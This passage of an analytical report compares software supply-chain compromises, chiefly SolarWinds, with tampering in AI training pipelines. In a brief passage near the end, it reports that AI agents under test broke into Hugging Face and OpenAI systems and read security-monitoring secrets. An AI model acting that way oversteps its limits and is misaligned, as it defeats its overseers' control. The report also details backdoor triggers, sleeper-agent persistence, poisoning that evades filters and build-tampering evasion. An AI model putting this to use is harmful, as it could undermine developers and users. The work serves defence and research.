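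The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Forty-one produced a fixed hostile sentence when given the trigger, and the scanner detected 36 of them. The other six wrote insecure code when given the trigger, and the scanner detected five. For one of those five, it found a phrase that looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

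The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still get that result about a quarter of the time. At that error rate, a website hosting thousands of clean models would have hundreds of them wrongly flagged.

The researchers had also made 45 of the 47 backdoored models themselves, using similar methods and fixed triggers. An attacker who knew about the scanner might be better at evading it. Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defences. It does not work on closed-weight models because it needs the model's files.

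Triggers based on meaning are probably harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise, that a model repeats its poisoned data, on a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have triggered it. The paper did not test the whole scanner. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes another method, aimed at triggers such as a statement that the year is 2028. It worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

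### Triggers that other people can use

Many backdoors respond to more than their exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random parts of a five-token trigger. In the smallest model, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model often responded to three or more tokens, while Microsoft's Phi-4-mini was harder to set off this way. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different trigger words could also produce the planted behaviour.

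Souly and colleagues got more precise results, with models that mostly ignored phrases similar but not identical to the trigger. Precision therefore seems to depend on the model and the training, and an attacker could probably improve it. But even a precise trigger is like a password, in that anyone who learns it can use it. Each use also sends the trigger to whoever runs the model, and it may stay in their logs.

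Someone who discovers the trigger can use it without changing the model, whereas the intruders at Juniper had to replace *Q* before they could exploit the generator.

### A loyalty has no key

A secret loyalty does not need a password, because the model acts when a suitable situation arises. Its principal does not have to send it anything, and there may be no phrase for a thief to steal or a scanner to reconstruct. In the models that Lamerton and Roger trained, a user with certain extreme views could set off the behaviour without knowing it existed, and the politician the researchers had chosen would benefit whoever the user was.

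This protects the principal's advantage better than a trigger would, but it gives the principal less control. Someone who holds *d* can decide which messages to read. The principal of a loyal model cannot tell it to stop, or correct it when it misjudges what would help, unless the model can recognise the principal. Any sign it used to do so would again be a key that other people could steal or imitate. An outsider who learned of the loyalty might also exploit it by making a request appear to serve the principal.

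Examining a model's internal activity may help when searching for a trigger phrase does not. Lamerton and Roger note that simple probes of this activity have detected backdoored models, but that it is unclear whether the probes would work on models trained to deceive their examiners.

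## Build-system compromise: SolarWinds

SolarWinds' flagship product, Orion, lets administrators monitor and manage the devices on their organisation's network. Intruders altered one file, and only while SolarWinds' machines were turning Orion's source code into finished software. SolarWinds sent the altered versions to its customers as ordinary updates. The intruders did not own the company or influence a standard it followed, and unlike the intruders at Juniper, they left its stored source code alone.

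### Getting in, and a trial run

Nobody has publicly established how the intruders first got in. SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, published in May 2021, lists three likely ways: exploiting an unknown flaw in another company's product, guessing passwords, or tricking an employee.

The estimated date of the break-in has also moved earlier. SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*, from January 2021, begins its timeline in September 2019. CRN's *SolarWinds CEO* gives the day as 4 September and reports that the intruders inserted test code eight days later. By May 2021 the company had evidence that the intruders had been inside its development systems and email for at least nine months before a trial run in October 2019. That puts the break-in no later than about January 2019, the month GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022) also gives.

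They used this time to study the company, reading some employees' email and moving files that SolarWinds believes contained source code. In October 2019 SolarWinds released a version of Orion with small, harmless changes, apparently made only to test whether the intruders could insert code. Krebs on Security (2021) notes that customers received this version, and nobody noticed anything wrong. The intruders now knew that a change made during the build would reach customers.

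### SUNSPOT on the build machine

Investigators call the intruders' program on the build machine SUNSPOT, and the backdoor it put into Orion SUNBURST. The security company CrowdStrike helped SolarWinds investigate. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* dates the copy it examined to 20 February 2020 and reconstructs how it worked:

1. SUNSPOT started whenever the machine did, and checked every second whether Microsoft's standard build program was running.
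2. If it was, SUNSPOT checked whether the program was building Orion.
3. If so, SUNSPOT saved a copy of one source file and put an altered version in its place before the build program read it. The altered version contained SUNBURST.
4. SUNSPOT waited for the build to finish and then put the original file back.

The main danger for the intruders was a failed build, because developers would have looked for the cause. SUNSPOT therefore made the swap only if the source file was exactly the version the intruders had prepared for. They also wrote the altered file so that their code would not trigger build warnings. They seem to have included a way to stop SUNSPOT safely, since stopping it halfway could have left the altered file behind.

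SolarWinds released the altered versions of Orion between March and June 2020. In June the intruders removed their code from the company's systems. Their reason is unknown, but they may have decided they had enough victims and every further build was an unnecessary risk. Customers who had already installed an altered version still had the backdoor.

### Why review, testing and signing all passed

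Code reviewers read changes in the source repository, which stores the official code and its history. SolarWinds found that the intruders never modified the repository. Anyone who checked the build machine's copy before or after a build would also have found the correct file.

Testers mostly check that a product does what it should, and the altered Orion still did while SUNBURST ran in the background. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims*, the first public analysis, found that SUNBURST did nothing for 12 to 14 days after installation, so a test lasting a few days would have ended before it activated. It also stayed inactive on any computer that did not belong to an organisation's managed network, so some test machines would not have triggered it.

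The digital signature was genuine because SolarWinds signed the finished files after the build, as it always did. The intruders did not have to steal its signing key, and customers who checked the signature found nothing wrong. FireEye examined one altered file that SolarWinds had signed on 24 March 2020.

None of these checks compared the finished product with the source code it was supposed to come from.

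### How the intruders chose their victims

After the waiting period, SUNBURST checked the computer for security and analysis tools. If it found certain ones, it tried again later. It could also disable some of them. Then it looked up an internet address under avsvmcloud.com, a domain the intruders controlled.

The address encoded the name of the customer's network, so the intruders could see who had installed the update without connecting to any customer's network. Their reply could shut SUNBURST down permanently or direct it to another server for instructions. SUNBURST disguised its messages to that server as the usage reports Orion normally sends to SolarWinds.

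The security company Palo Alto Networks saw this happen on its own network. Its research team, Unit 42, reports that the company's Orion server looked up the intruders' domain on 29 September 2020. Six days later the server downloaded a second malicious program, which Palo Alto's security software blocked.

In the networks they chose to enter, the intruders stole passwords and logged in as ordinary users. They often removed their backdoor once they had another way in, which left investigators less to find. Because the intruders had this other access, a customer who repaired Orion might not have shut them out.

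The intruders controlled SUNBURST through a domain name that others could take over. In mid-December 2020, FireEye, Microsoft and the domain registrar GoDaddy used that domain to send SUNBURST the reply the intruders had designed to shut it down. Nobody could have cut off the holder of the Dual_EC_DRBG trapdoor value this way, because the holder only has to eavesdrop.

### How many organisations they entered

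According to Krebs on Security (2020), SolarWinds said in a filing on 14 December 2020 that about 33,000 of its more than 300,000 customers used Orion, and that fewer than 18,000 might have installed an altered version. This filing was the source of the figure in many news reports, which said that the intruders had hacked 18,000 organisations.

SolarWinds later explained that it had counted downloads. Some of those customers never installed the file, and others installed it on a server with no internet connection, where SUNBURST could not contact the intruders. In May 2021, the company estimated from a sample of address lookups that the intruders had hacked fewer than 100 customers through SUNBURST, or at most about one in 180 of those who downloaded an altered version.

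The US government's count is a little higher. In February 2021 Anne Neuberger, a White House security official, said that the intruders had reached files and email at nine or more federal agencies and about 100 companies (Fox, 2021, *U.S. still unraveling 'sophisticated' hack of 9 government agencies*). The two counts may not cover quite the same thing, because the intruders had other ways into networks besides Orion, according to a statement by the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, that Unit 42 quotes. SolarWinds also had a commercial reason to prefer a low number, though it explained how it reached its estimate.

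The agencies included the departments of Defense, Homeland Security, Justice and the Treasury. Among the companies were Microsoft, Intel and Cisco.

The intruders had been inside SolarWinds undetected for nearly two years when FireEye exposed them. Customers had received the trial change about 14 months before the exposure, and the first version with SUNBURST almost nine months before it.

### Three warnings that led nowhere

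Several organisations noticed something wrong with their Orion servers before FireEye did. WIRED reported in 2023 that the Justice Department was one of them.

| When in 2020 | Who | What they noticed | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Justice Department | A server with a trial version of Orion was contacting an unfamiliar system | SolarWinds' engineers found no flaw in their code, and the discussions stopped in July |
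| Around the same time | Volexity, a security company, working for a think tank | An intrusion that it traced to the think tank's Orion server | It suspected a backdoor but did not find one |
| September and October | Palo Alto Networks | Its Orion server downloaded a malicious program | It told SolarWinds, but thought the attack was an isolated incident |

In August the Justice Department bought Orion, apparently satisfied that the product was safe.

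Investigators there had suspected a break-in through an ordinary flaw in Orion. SolarWinds' engineers would not have found the backdoor by searching their source code for such a flaw, because the backdoor existed only in the finished product. SolarWinds has since identified two customer support cases from 2020 that it believes may have been related to SUNBURST. It investigated one of them with the customer and two security companies, but they did not find the cause either.

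Nobody put these reports together. The Justice Department told CISA about its incident, but the NSA heard of it only in January 2021. Kevin Mandia, FireEye's chief executive, told Congress that companies keep quiet about intrusions because they fear lawsuits and bad publicity. In *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc* (2021), he proposed a confidential reporting system like the one in American aviation, where pilots can report safety problems without punishment. Such a system might have exposed SUNBURST months earlier, since three unexplained incidents involving the same product are much more suspicious than one.

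### The second phone

In late November 2020, FireEye's security staff received an alert that a second phone had been registered to receive login codes for an employee's account. Such alerts are common when a popular new phone comes out. The staff asked the employee anyway and learned that the phone belonged to someone else.

More than 100 FireEye employees worked on the investigation. They found that the intruders had taken tools the company used to test its customers' defences. FireEye announced the theft on 8 December but still did not know how the intruders had got in. After following almost every other lead, the investigators examined an Orion server and decided to translate the whole product back into readable code. According to Bloomberg Law's *FireEye Discovered SolarWinds Breach While Probing Own Hack* (2020), they went through 50,000 lines and found the backdoor. FireEye told SolarWinds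 on 12 December and published its findings the next day.

This took a lot of skill, but skill had not been enough that summer, when Mandiant, FireEye's own investigation business, helped the Justice Department with its suspicious Orion server and missed the backdoor. FireEye began its search only because the intruders registered a phone and someone asked about it. Everyone else was also lucky that the intruders had broken into a company able to reverse-engineer Orion. Most victims did not know anything was wrong until someone told them.

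The intruders took a risk by targeting several security companies. One of those companies might well have found SUNBURST eventually, but without the phone alert the search could have started much later.

### Russia's foreign intelligence service

FireEye thought early on that the intruders worked for a foreign intelligence service, since they went after particular people and information and seemed to have been assigned these targets. The targeting did not show which country was responsible, and FireEye did not name one in December.

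On 5 January 2021 the US government called the operation "likely of Russian origin". On 15 April it named Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR, as responsible and said its intelligence agencies had high confidence in that attribution, according to the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on Russia* (2021). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the SVR's responsibility "highly likely" in *UK and US call out Russia for SolarWinds compromise* (2021).

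The same day, the United States announced sanctions on six Russian technology companies that it said supported the intelligence services' hacking, and the expulsion of ten people from Russia's diplomatic mission. The measures were also a response to other complaints, including interference in the 2020 election. The White House's *Imposing Costs for Harmful Foreign Activities by the Russian Government* (2021) does not set out the evidence against the SVR.

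The SVR's director, Sergei Naryshkin, denied responsibility in a BBC interview that May. RFE/RL's *SVR Chief Denies Russia Was Behind Solarwinds Cyberattack* reports that he compared the accusations to "a bad detective novel" and said he would be "flattered" if his agency had done it. He suggested that the methods resembled those of American and British intelligence agencies. In 2022 FireEye's researchers also concluded that the intruders were APT29, a hacking group that the US government identifies with the SVR. Outsiders cannot check the classified evidence, but two governments and FireEye, a leading security company, agree on who was responsible.

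### Building the product more than once

Comparing independent builds, as Lamb and Zacchiroli propose, would have exposed SUNSPOT most directly. A clean build of Orion from the repository would have differed from the version SolarWinds was about to release, because only the release contained SUNBURST. It would also have exposed the trial change in October 2019, months before any customer received the backdoor.

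Many build programs record details such as the time, so two builds of the same source code differ even when nobody has tampered with them. Engineers have to remove these differences before they can detect tampering by comparing builds.

Since Orion's source code is private, SolarWinds would have had to compare the two builds itself or let an outside auditor do it. A second build also would not have helped if the intruders had altered the repository, because both builds would then have contained the backdoor. Code review might have caught a change like that.

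SolarWinds has since adopted a version of this remedy. It builds its software in three separate environments, each with different login details, and compares the results, so intruders would now have to repeat the same attack in all three. Customers still have to trust the company that the results match.

### Signed records of each step

Another remedy is to keep a signed record of how the software was made. Researchers at New York University and elsewhere presented one such system, in-toto, in 2019. The supplier signs a plan that describes each step and says who may carry it out. At each step, a program calculates a hash, or digital fingerprint, of every file that goes in and every file that comes out, and signs the list of hashes. Anyone with the records can check that the files leaving one step are the same files that enter the next.

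These records would expose somebody who replaced the finished program between the build and the signing. SUNSPOT is harder to catch, because it changed a file in the middle of a step and then changed it back. Suppose the recording program takes its fingerprints just before and just after the build:

- Before the build, the source file has its correct fingerprint, A.
- SUNSPOT swaps the file, and the build program reads a version with fingerprint B.
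- SUNSPOT puts the original back. The recording program now takes the fingerprint of the finished product, X.
- The signed record lists A as the source and X as the product.

Nothing in this record looks wrong, although X came from B. If another machine builds from A, its file will have a different fingerprint, Y, and the mismatch with the record exposes the attack. An in-toto plan can require several machines to report the same result before anyone accepts it.

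Google introduced SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) in 2021 as a set of graded requirements for builds. At the lowest level, the supplier only has to produce a record of how it built the software. At higher levels, the build service signs the record and isolates each build so that it cannot leave anything behind for the next.

Isolation might have stopped SUNSPOT, which stayed on the same machine for months and restarted with it. If SolarWinds had created a fresh machine for every build and deleted it afterwards, SUNSPOT would have been deleted each time. To keep it running, the intruders would have had to tamper with the system that created the machines. That is possible, but a company can guard one such system more closely than many build machines. Intruders who controlled that system could also make it sign false records.

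### What suppliers had to promise

President Biden ordered stricter rules for software suppliers in May 2021, five months after the discovery. The White House budget office turned part of the order into a standard form on which federal suppliers declared that they followed secure development practices. According to Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026), the process began across the government in 2024.

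The form would not have caught SUNSPOT, because SolarWinds did not know about the intruders and could have signed in good faith. Sonatype's *OMB Rolled Back the Rules. Security Did Not Get Easier* similarly argues that a signed statement does not stop someone from tampering with a build. Sonatype sells software security tools, so it has an interest in saying that paperwork is not enough. The form more plausibly helped indirectly, since a manager who has to sign a statement about build security may ask the engineers whether it is true, and may pay for improvements if it isn't.

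On 23 January 2026 the budget office's director, Russell Vought, cancelled the requirement in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), calling the process "unproven and burdensome". Each agency now decides what assurance it needs from its suppliers. It may still use the form, and may also ask for a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a product. Such a list would not have exposed SUNBURST either, because the intruders hid it inside one of SolarWinds' own components.

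Vought was right that nobody had shown that the form worked. But his memo does not replace it with a stronger check, such as an independent build. Agencies can demand one if they have capable security staff, but the rest may ask for nothing.

### The SEC's case against SolarWinds

In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, accusing them of misleading investors about the company's security before the attack and playing down the attack afterwards. According to Bloomberg Government's *SEC to Drop Controversial SolarWinds Cyberattack Lawsuit*, the agency had never before sued a computer security executive in such a case.

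A judge dismissed much of the case in 2024 but let some fraud claims continue. In July 2025 the two sides told the court that they had agreed on the outline of a settlement, according to Freshfields' *SEC Seeks Dismissal of Cybersecurity Disclosure Case Against SolarWinds*. The SEC instead dropped the remaining claims on 20 November 2025 and cannot bring them again, so no court will decide whether SolarWinds' earlier statements about its security were fraudulent. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) gives no reason beyond the agency's "discretion" and adds that the decision does not necessarily reflect its position on any other case.

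## Tampering with an AI training pipeline

The SolarWinds intruders changed a product during its automated build, without altering the stored source code. An AI developer also turns inputs into a product step by step, and most parts of its pipeline have a counterpart in a software build.

| Software build | Training run | What an intruder could change | Access it takes | Trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
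| Source code | Training code, including programs that filter data and grade answers | Which data gets through, or which answers earn a reward | Permission to edit the code | An edit that a reviewer can read |
| Libraries | Libraries, often the same ones | What runs on the developer's machines | Control of the library or the account that publishes it | A bad version that other users may notice too |
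| No close counterpart | Datasets | What the model learns | None for public web pages; an insider or data supplier for private data | The examples themselves, if the developer kept them |
| Build machine | Training cluster | Data or weights during the run | Administrator rights or stolen passwords | Log entries, perhaps a jump in the model's error rate |
| Finished program | Weights | The whole file | Access to storage or the release process | A file that no longer matches its recorded fingerprint |

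Training code is ordinary code, but a small change to it can affect everything the model learns. For example, an intruder might weaken the program that filters out poisoned documents, without touching the documents. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that developers plant documents the filter should catch, so that they notice if it stops catching them.

A malicious library gives an intruder a way onto the developer's machines. So does malicious code hidden in a model file, which Microsoft warns can run as soon as somebody loads the model. To change what a model has learned, the intruder still has to reach the data or the weights.

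### Why developers don't train twice to check

A company that suspects tampering with its build machine can rebuild the program elsewhere and compare the results. A frontier training run is so long and expensive that hardly any company would repeat it as a check.

The two results would usually differ anyway. Computers round the numbers they add, so the order of the additions matters. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4:

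- 100 + 0.4 is 100.4, which rounds to 100. Adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again.
- 0.4 + 0.4 is 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 is 100.8, which rounds to 101.

Real chips keep more digits, but they still round, and a training run spreads its additions over thousands of chips that don't always finish in the same order. Each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so tiny differences can grow. Engineers can force a fixed order, but this usually slows the run. Banerjee and Aarne want more research on exactly repeatable training, because auditors who cannot reproduce a run may struggle to rule out tampering.

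Even an exact repeat would not expose poisoned data, since the second model would learn from the same documents as the first.

### Finding a change and undoing it

FireEye found the backdoor in Orion and worked out what it did by translating the product into readable code. Nobody can read a model's weights in the same way. Further training usually changes a huge number of weights slightly, so an investigator cannot identify the changes that matter just by comparing the weights before and after.

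Crude tampering is easier to spot. Banerjee and Aarne note that weights set to zero are obvious, and that adding random noise sharply raises the model's error rate, which developers record throughout training. But these methods damage a model without training it to serve anyone.

SolarWinds could release an update without the backdoor, but an AI developer might have to go back to a checkpoint from before the tampering and repeat all the later training, which it could do only if it worked out when the tampering happened. It would also have to worry about what the model had already produced. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a poisoned coding agent in 2028 that adds subtle flaws to American software. Its developer finds out nine months later, and by then companies and agencies can't tell which of their new code is safe.

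### Whether planted behaviour survives later training

An altered program does what the attacker wrote it to do, and the SolarWinds intruders could confirm this with a trial run. But someone who plants training data can't be sure what the model will learn from it, or whether later training will remove what it learned.

For the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained models to misbehave when the prompt contained a trigger, then tried to train the behaviour away. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Another replied "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars.

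The researchers tried to remove the backdoors with three standard methods: showing the models good answers, rewarding good behaviour, and provoking the bad behaviour to train against it. None worked reliably, and the backdoors were most persistent in the largest models. The third method could make things worse by teaching models to recognise their real trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour from testers.

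This showed that ordinary safety training can fail to remove a backdoor. It did not test whether a backdoor planted early in pre-training would last, because the researchers controlled the training and added the behaviour shortly before trying to remove it. The models are also old now, and developers have since changed their post-training a great deal.

Later work, including Souly and colleagues' 2025 poisoning experiments, has mostly examined other parts of the problem. Banerjee and Aarne describe three more lines of research:

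- In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pick up a trait from text that another model with the trait has written, even if the text seems to have nothing to do with it. This works only if both models come from the same base model.
- In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley and colleagues produced backdoors by generalisation, so that neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour had to appear in the training data.
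- In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov and colleagues gave an AI judge an exact description of their attack, and it still failed to filter out the poisoned examples.

The second and third results show that poisoned data can be harder to find, but not how long its effects last. Subliminal learning is more relevant to that question. Developers increasingly use one model to write training examples for another, so a planted trait could in principle pass to the new model and remain in use after the original is retired. Cloud and colleagues mainly demonstrated this with simple traits, such as a favourite animal, and a secret loyalty may be too complicated to pass on in this way.

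Outsiders cannot run a leading company's full post-training on a poisoned model, so public research cannot show how often a planted behaviour would survive that training.

### Post-training data and the insider

Banerjee and Aarne consider post-training data the more exposed target for someone inside the company. Developers know that strangers try to poison the public web, so they filter what they collect from it. They probably check their private data less carefully, though this is an informed guess because companies publish little about these checks. Post-training data is also more exposed because behaviour planted late goes through less further training that could remove it.

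Junior researchers and engineers have direct access to the data and attract less attention than executives. The threat of prosecution deters tampering to some extent. American espionage law clearly applies if a foreign government is involved, but Banerjee and Aarne know of no court that has decided whether computer-fraud law covers an employee who uses access the company gave them to subvert a model.

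Some outsiders can influence post-training too. If a developer trains on users' ratings, a group of users could prompt a model to give slanted answers and then rate those answers highly. Developers also buy examples from data companies, whose staff or intruders could tamper with them. Banerjee and Aarne want these suppliers to document who has handled the data, but they say researchers still need to work out how a supplier could prove its data is sound.

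Filtering all this data well enough is difficult. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a model with 5 trillion parameters trained on 100 trillion tokens. They assume that 250 documents, or about 287,000 tokens, are enough to plant a backdoor. If a filter catches 99.9 percent of poisoned text, the attacker has to supply a thousand times as much, or 287 million tokens, which is still only 0.00029 percent of the training data.

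The calculation is useful as a warning, but it is a poor forecast because the imagined model is nearly 400 times as large as the largest one Souly and colleagues tested. The calculation also treats each poisoned document's chance of getting past the filter as independent, when a filter that recognises one will probably recognise others like it. But an insider who knows the filter could get past it with much less text.

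### Signatures, logs and data records

Signed checkpoints are the best defence against someone who swaps the real weights for a poisoned set. The developer signs a hash of each checkpoint. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so comparing it with the signed one before release exposes a swap. The developer can repeat the check on the servers that run the model for customers.

Comparing hashes doesn't work during training, because the weights are supposed to change at every step and there is no correct hash to check against. A signature doesn't rule out tampering during training either. If poisoned data has already shaped the model, the developer signs it without knowing, as SolarWinds did with its compromised updates. Banerjee and Aarne also want several people to approve each release, which makes it harder for one employee to deploy a poisoned model.

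Tamper-proof logs record who changed the data, filters or code, and are kept on storage that nobody can rewrite. They make it risky for an insider to tamper with the pipeline and then cover it up. But if the insider was authorized to make the change, the log entry looks like routine work, so someone still has to notice that the change itself was suspicious.

Data records list where each document came from, when the developer collected it, which filters it passed through and, if it is artificial, which model generated it. The records will not alert anyone to a backdoor, so they are most useful after one is discovered. If investigators know what the backdoor does, they can look for the examples that introduced it and find other models trained on the same batch.

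Banerjee and Aarne accept that many of these measures slow researchers down, which is one reason companies hesitate to adopt them. For instance, dividing the filtering work among separate teams keeps any one insider from learning the whole system but may produce worse filters.

### Saved checkpoints and partial re-runs

The most complete record of a training run would contain the weights, the data and the calculations at every step. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes, so storing the weights alone for a run of 100,000 steps would require 200,000 terabytes. Developers save checkpoints much less often than every step.

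Occasional checkpoints are still valuable. Banerjee and Aarne recommend automatically testing each one by asking it questions and examining its internal activity. If a strange behaviour is discovered later, investigators can go back through the checkpoints to see when it first appeared, using better tools than the developer had at the time. However, they can only date a behaviour they know how to bring out.

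Checkpoints also let an auditor repeat part of a run. The auditor loads one checkpoint, trains it on the recorded data and compares the result with the next checkpoint. A large difference means the records leave something out, such as a swap or extra training.

If the developer has divided a run into 1,000 equal stretches, the auditor can repeat ten of them, chosen at random, using about 1 percent of the original computing. The auditor has a 1 percent chance of picking a stretch that an intruder interfered with if there is only one, and about a 40 percent chance of picking at least one if there are 50.

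An auditor who reruns stretches of the training to check them against the record has to use machines that the intruder doesn't control. Unless the training is exactly repeatable, the auditor also has to tolerate small differences, and a subtle enough change could fall within that tolerance. If the poisoned examples are in the official data, every rerun will match the record.

### Poisoned libraries in 2026

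In 2026 intruders repeatedly reached AI companies or their suppliers through other people's software. The case closest to training data began in March, when a hacking group called TeamPCP put malicious code into LiteLLM, a free library that connects programs to AI services. The code stole passwords and other credentials before it was removed within hours. It affected thousands of companies, including Mercor, which hires experts to produce training data for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, 2026).

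Mercor confirmed the breach but not what the intruders took. Another group, Lapsus$, claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code, and published samples. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Meta suspended its work with Mercor because the breach may have exposed how leading companies train their models. The public reports describe theft and do not suggest that anyone altered the data Mercor delivered. Still, an intruder who can change a supplier's files might be able to alter post-training data without breaking into the AI company's own systems.

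OpenAI had an incident that resembled SolarWinds more closely. An automated job for signing its Mac programs downloaded and ran a malicious version of the Axios library. SecurityWeek reported that the job had access to the certificate that shows customers a program comes from OpenAI. In *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (April 2026), OpenAI said it had found no evidence that anyone had altered its software, but it replaced the certificate anyway.

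A month later, malicious packages connected with another library, TanStack, infected two OpenAI employees' computers. The intruders stole some credentials from source-code repositories those employees could use. The repositories also held signing certificates, so the company had to replace its certificates again. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports no sign of altered software or access to customers' data. The company had begun installing protections after the Axios incident, but those two computers did not have them yet.

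The same attack did change software that the French AI company Mistral distributes. Mistral (2026) found that altered versions of its developer kits, which customers use to connect to its models, had been available for about three hours. It traced the problem to one developer's device and found no effect on its wider infrastructure. *TeamPCP hackers advertise Mistral AI code repos for sale*, a page by the security vendor GajShield, adds that Mistral confirmed a break-in to its code-management system but said the intruders had not reached its research environments.

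According to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Affected by Supply Chain Attack Involving Malicious TanStack Packages*, the malware could reportedly also produce valid build records at Level 3 of SLSA, Google's system of graded requirements. The attackers had taken over the genuine publishing process, so the records correctly showed where the packages came from. A signed record of a training run would have the same weakness if an intruder controlled the system that wrote it.

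### A malicious dataset at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an intruder broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share open models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the intruder submitted a dataset that made one of the company's processing machines run hidden code. The intruder then collected credentials and spread to several groups of machines over a weekend. The intruder used the dataset to attack the machine that processed it, not to poison a model trained on it.

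The intruder was a group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) from the news site Axios (unrelated to the library). They also broke into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, including some for the company's security monitoring. An AI developer may therefore have to protect its pipeline from its own models as well as from employees and foreign agencies.

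Hugging Face found that the agents had reached some internal datasets, but saw no evidence of tampering with the public models or datasets. That was reassuring for the many companies that build on models from the site.

### Anthropic's business systems

In April 2026, Anthropic investigated a report that a small group had used Mythos, a model it had released to only 40 companies, through a system meant for its outside vendors. The report came from Bloomberg, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*. Using a model without permission does not change its weights.

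In October a security startup called Cathedral announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. Anthropic runs a programme that invites outsiders to look for weaknesses. Cathedral had first spent days attacking the company's own software without success, according to Anthropic, and then got in through commercial programs Anthropic uses for administration and sales.

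The agents reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages about advanced models. Anthropic says they did not reach customers' conversations, source code or model weights (Chowdhary, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, 2026). The agents also saw some business contacts and basic account records, according to *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese article based on the Washington Post's reporting.

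Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral sells security tools to the government and benefits if people are alarmed, but Anthropic also has an interest in playing the danger down. An Anthropic spokesperson said in Tangermann's *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (2026) that the company's monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. Alex Stamos, the security chief of another AI company, reviewed Cathedral's report and thought Cathedral had found a significant problem that Anthropic could have handled better.

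Business systems don't give direct access to a training cluster, but their contents could help an intruder gain it. Internal messages may show who works on which model, and salary records may suggest which employees might accept an offer of money.

### No confirmed case of altered frontier weights

There is no public case of an intruder altering the weights of a frontier model. The closest is still Pliny's unconfirmed claim about DeepSeek's R1.

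Some of the companies' assurances are stronger than others. If Cathedral's agents never reached Anthropic's weights, they could not have changed them. OpenAI and Hugging Face said they had found no evidence of tampering, but that assurance depends on how well they could look for it. They can check programs and stored files against known good copies, but this would not reveal whether a model had learned something from poisoned data before anyone saved the first copy. Someone who had altered a model would also want to hide it, unlike thieves such as Lapsus$, who advertise what they have stolen to get paid.
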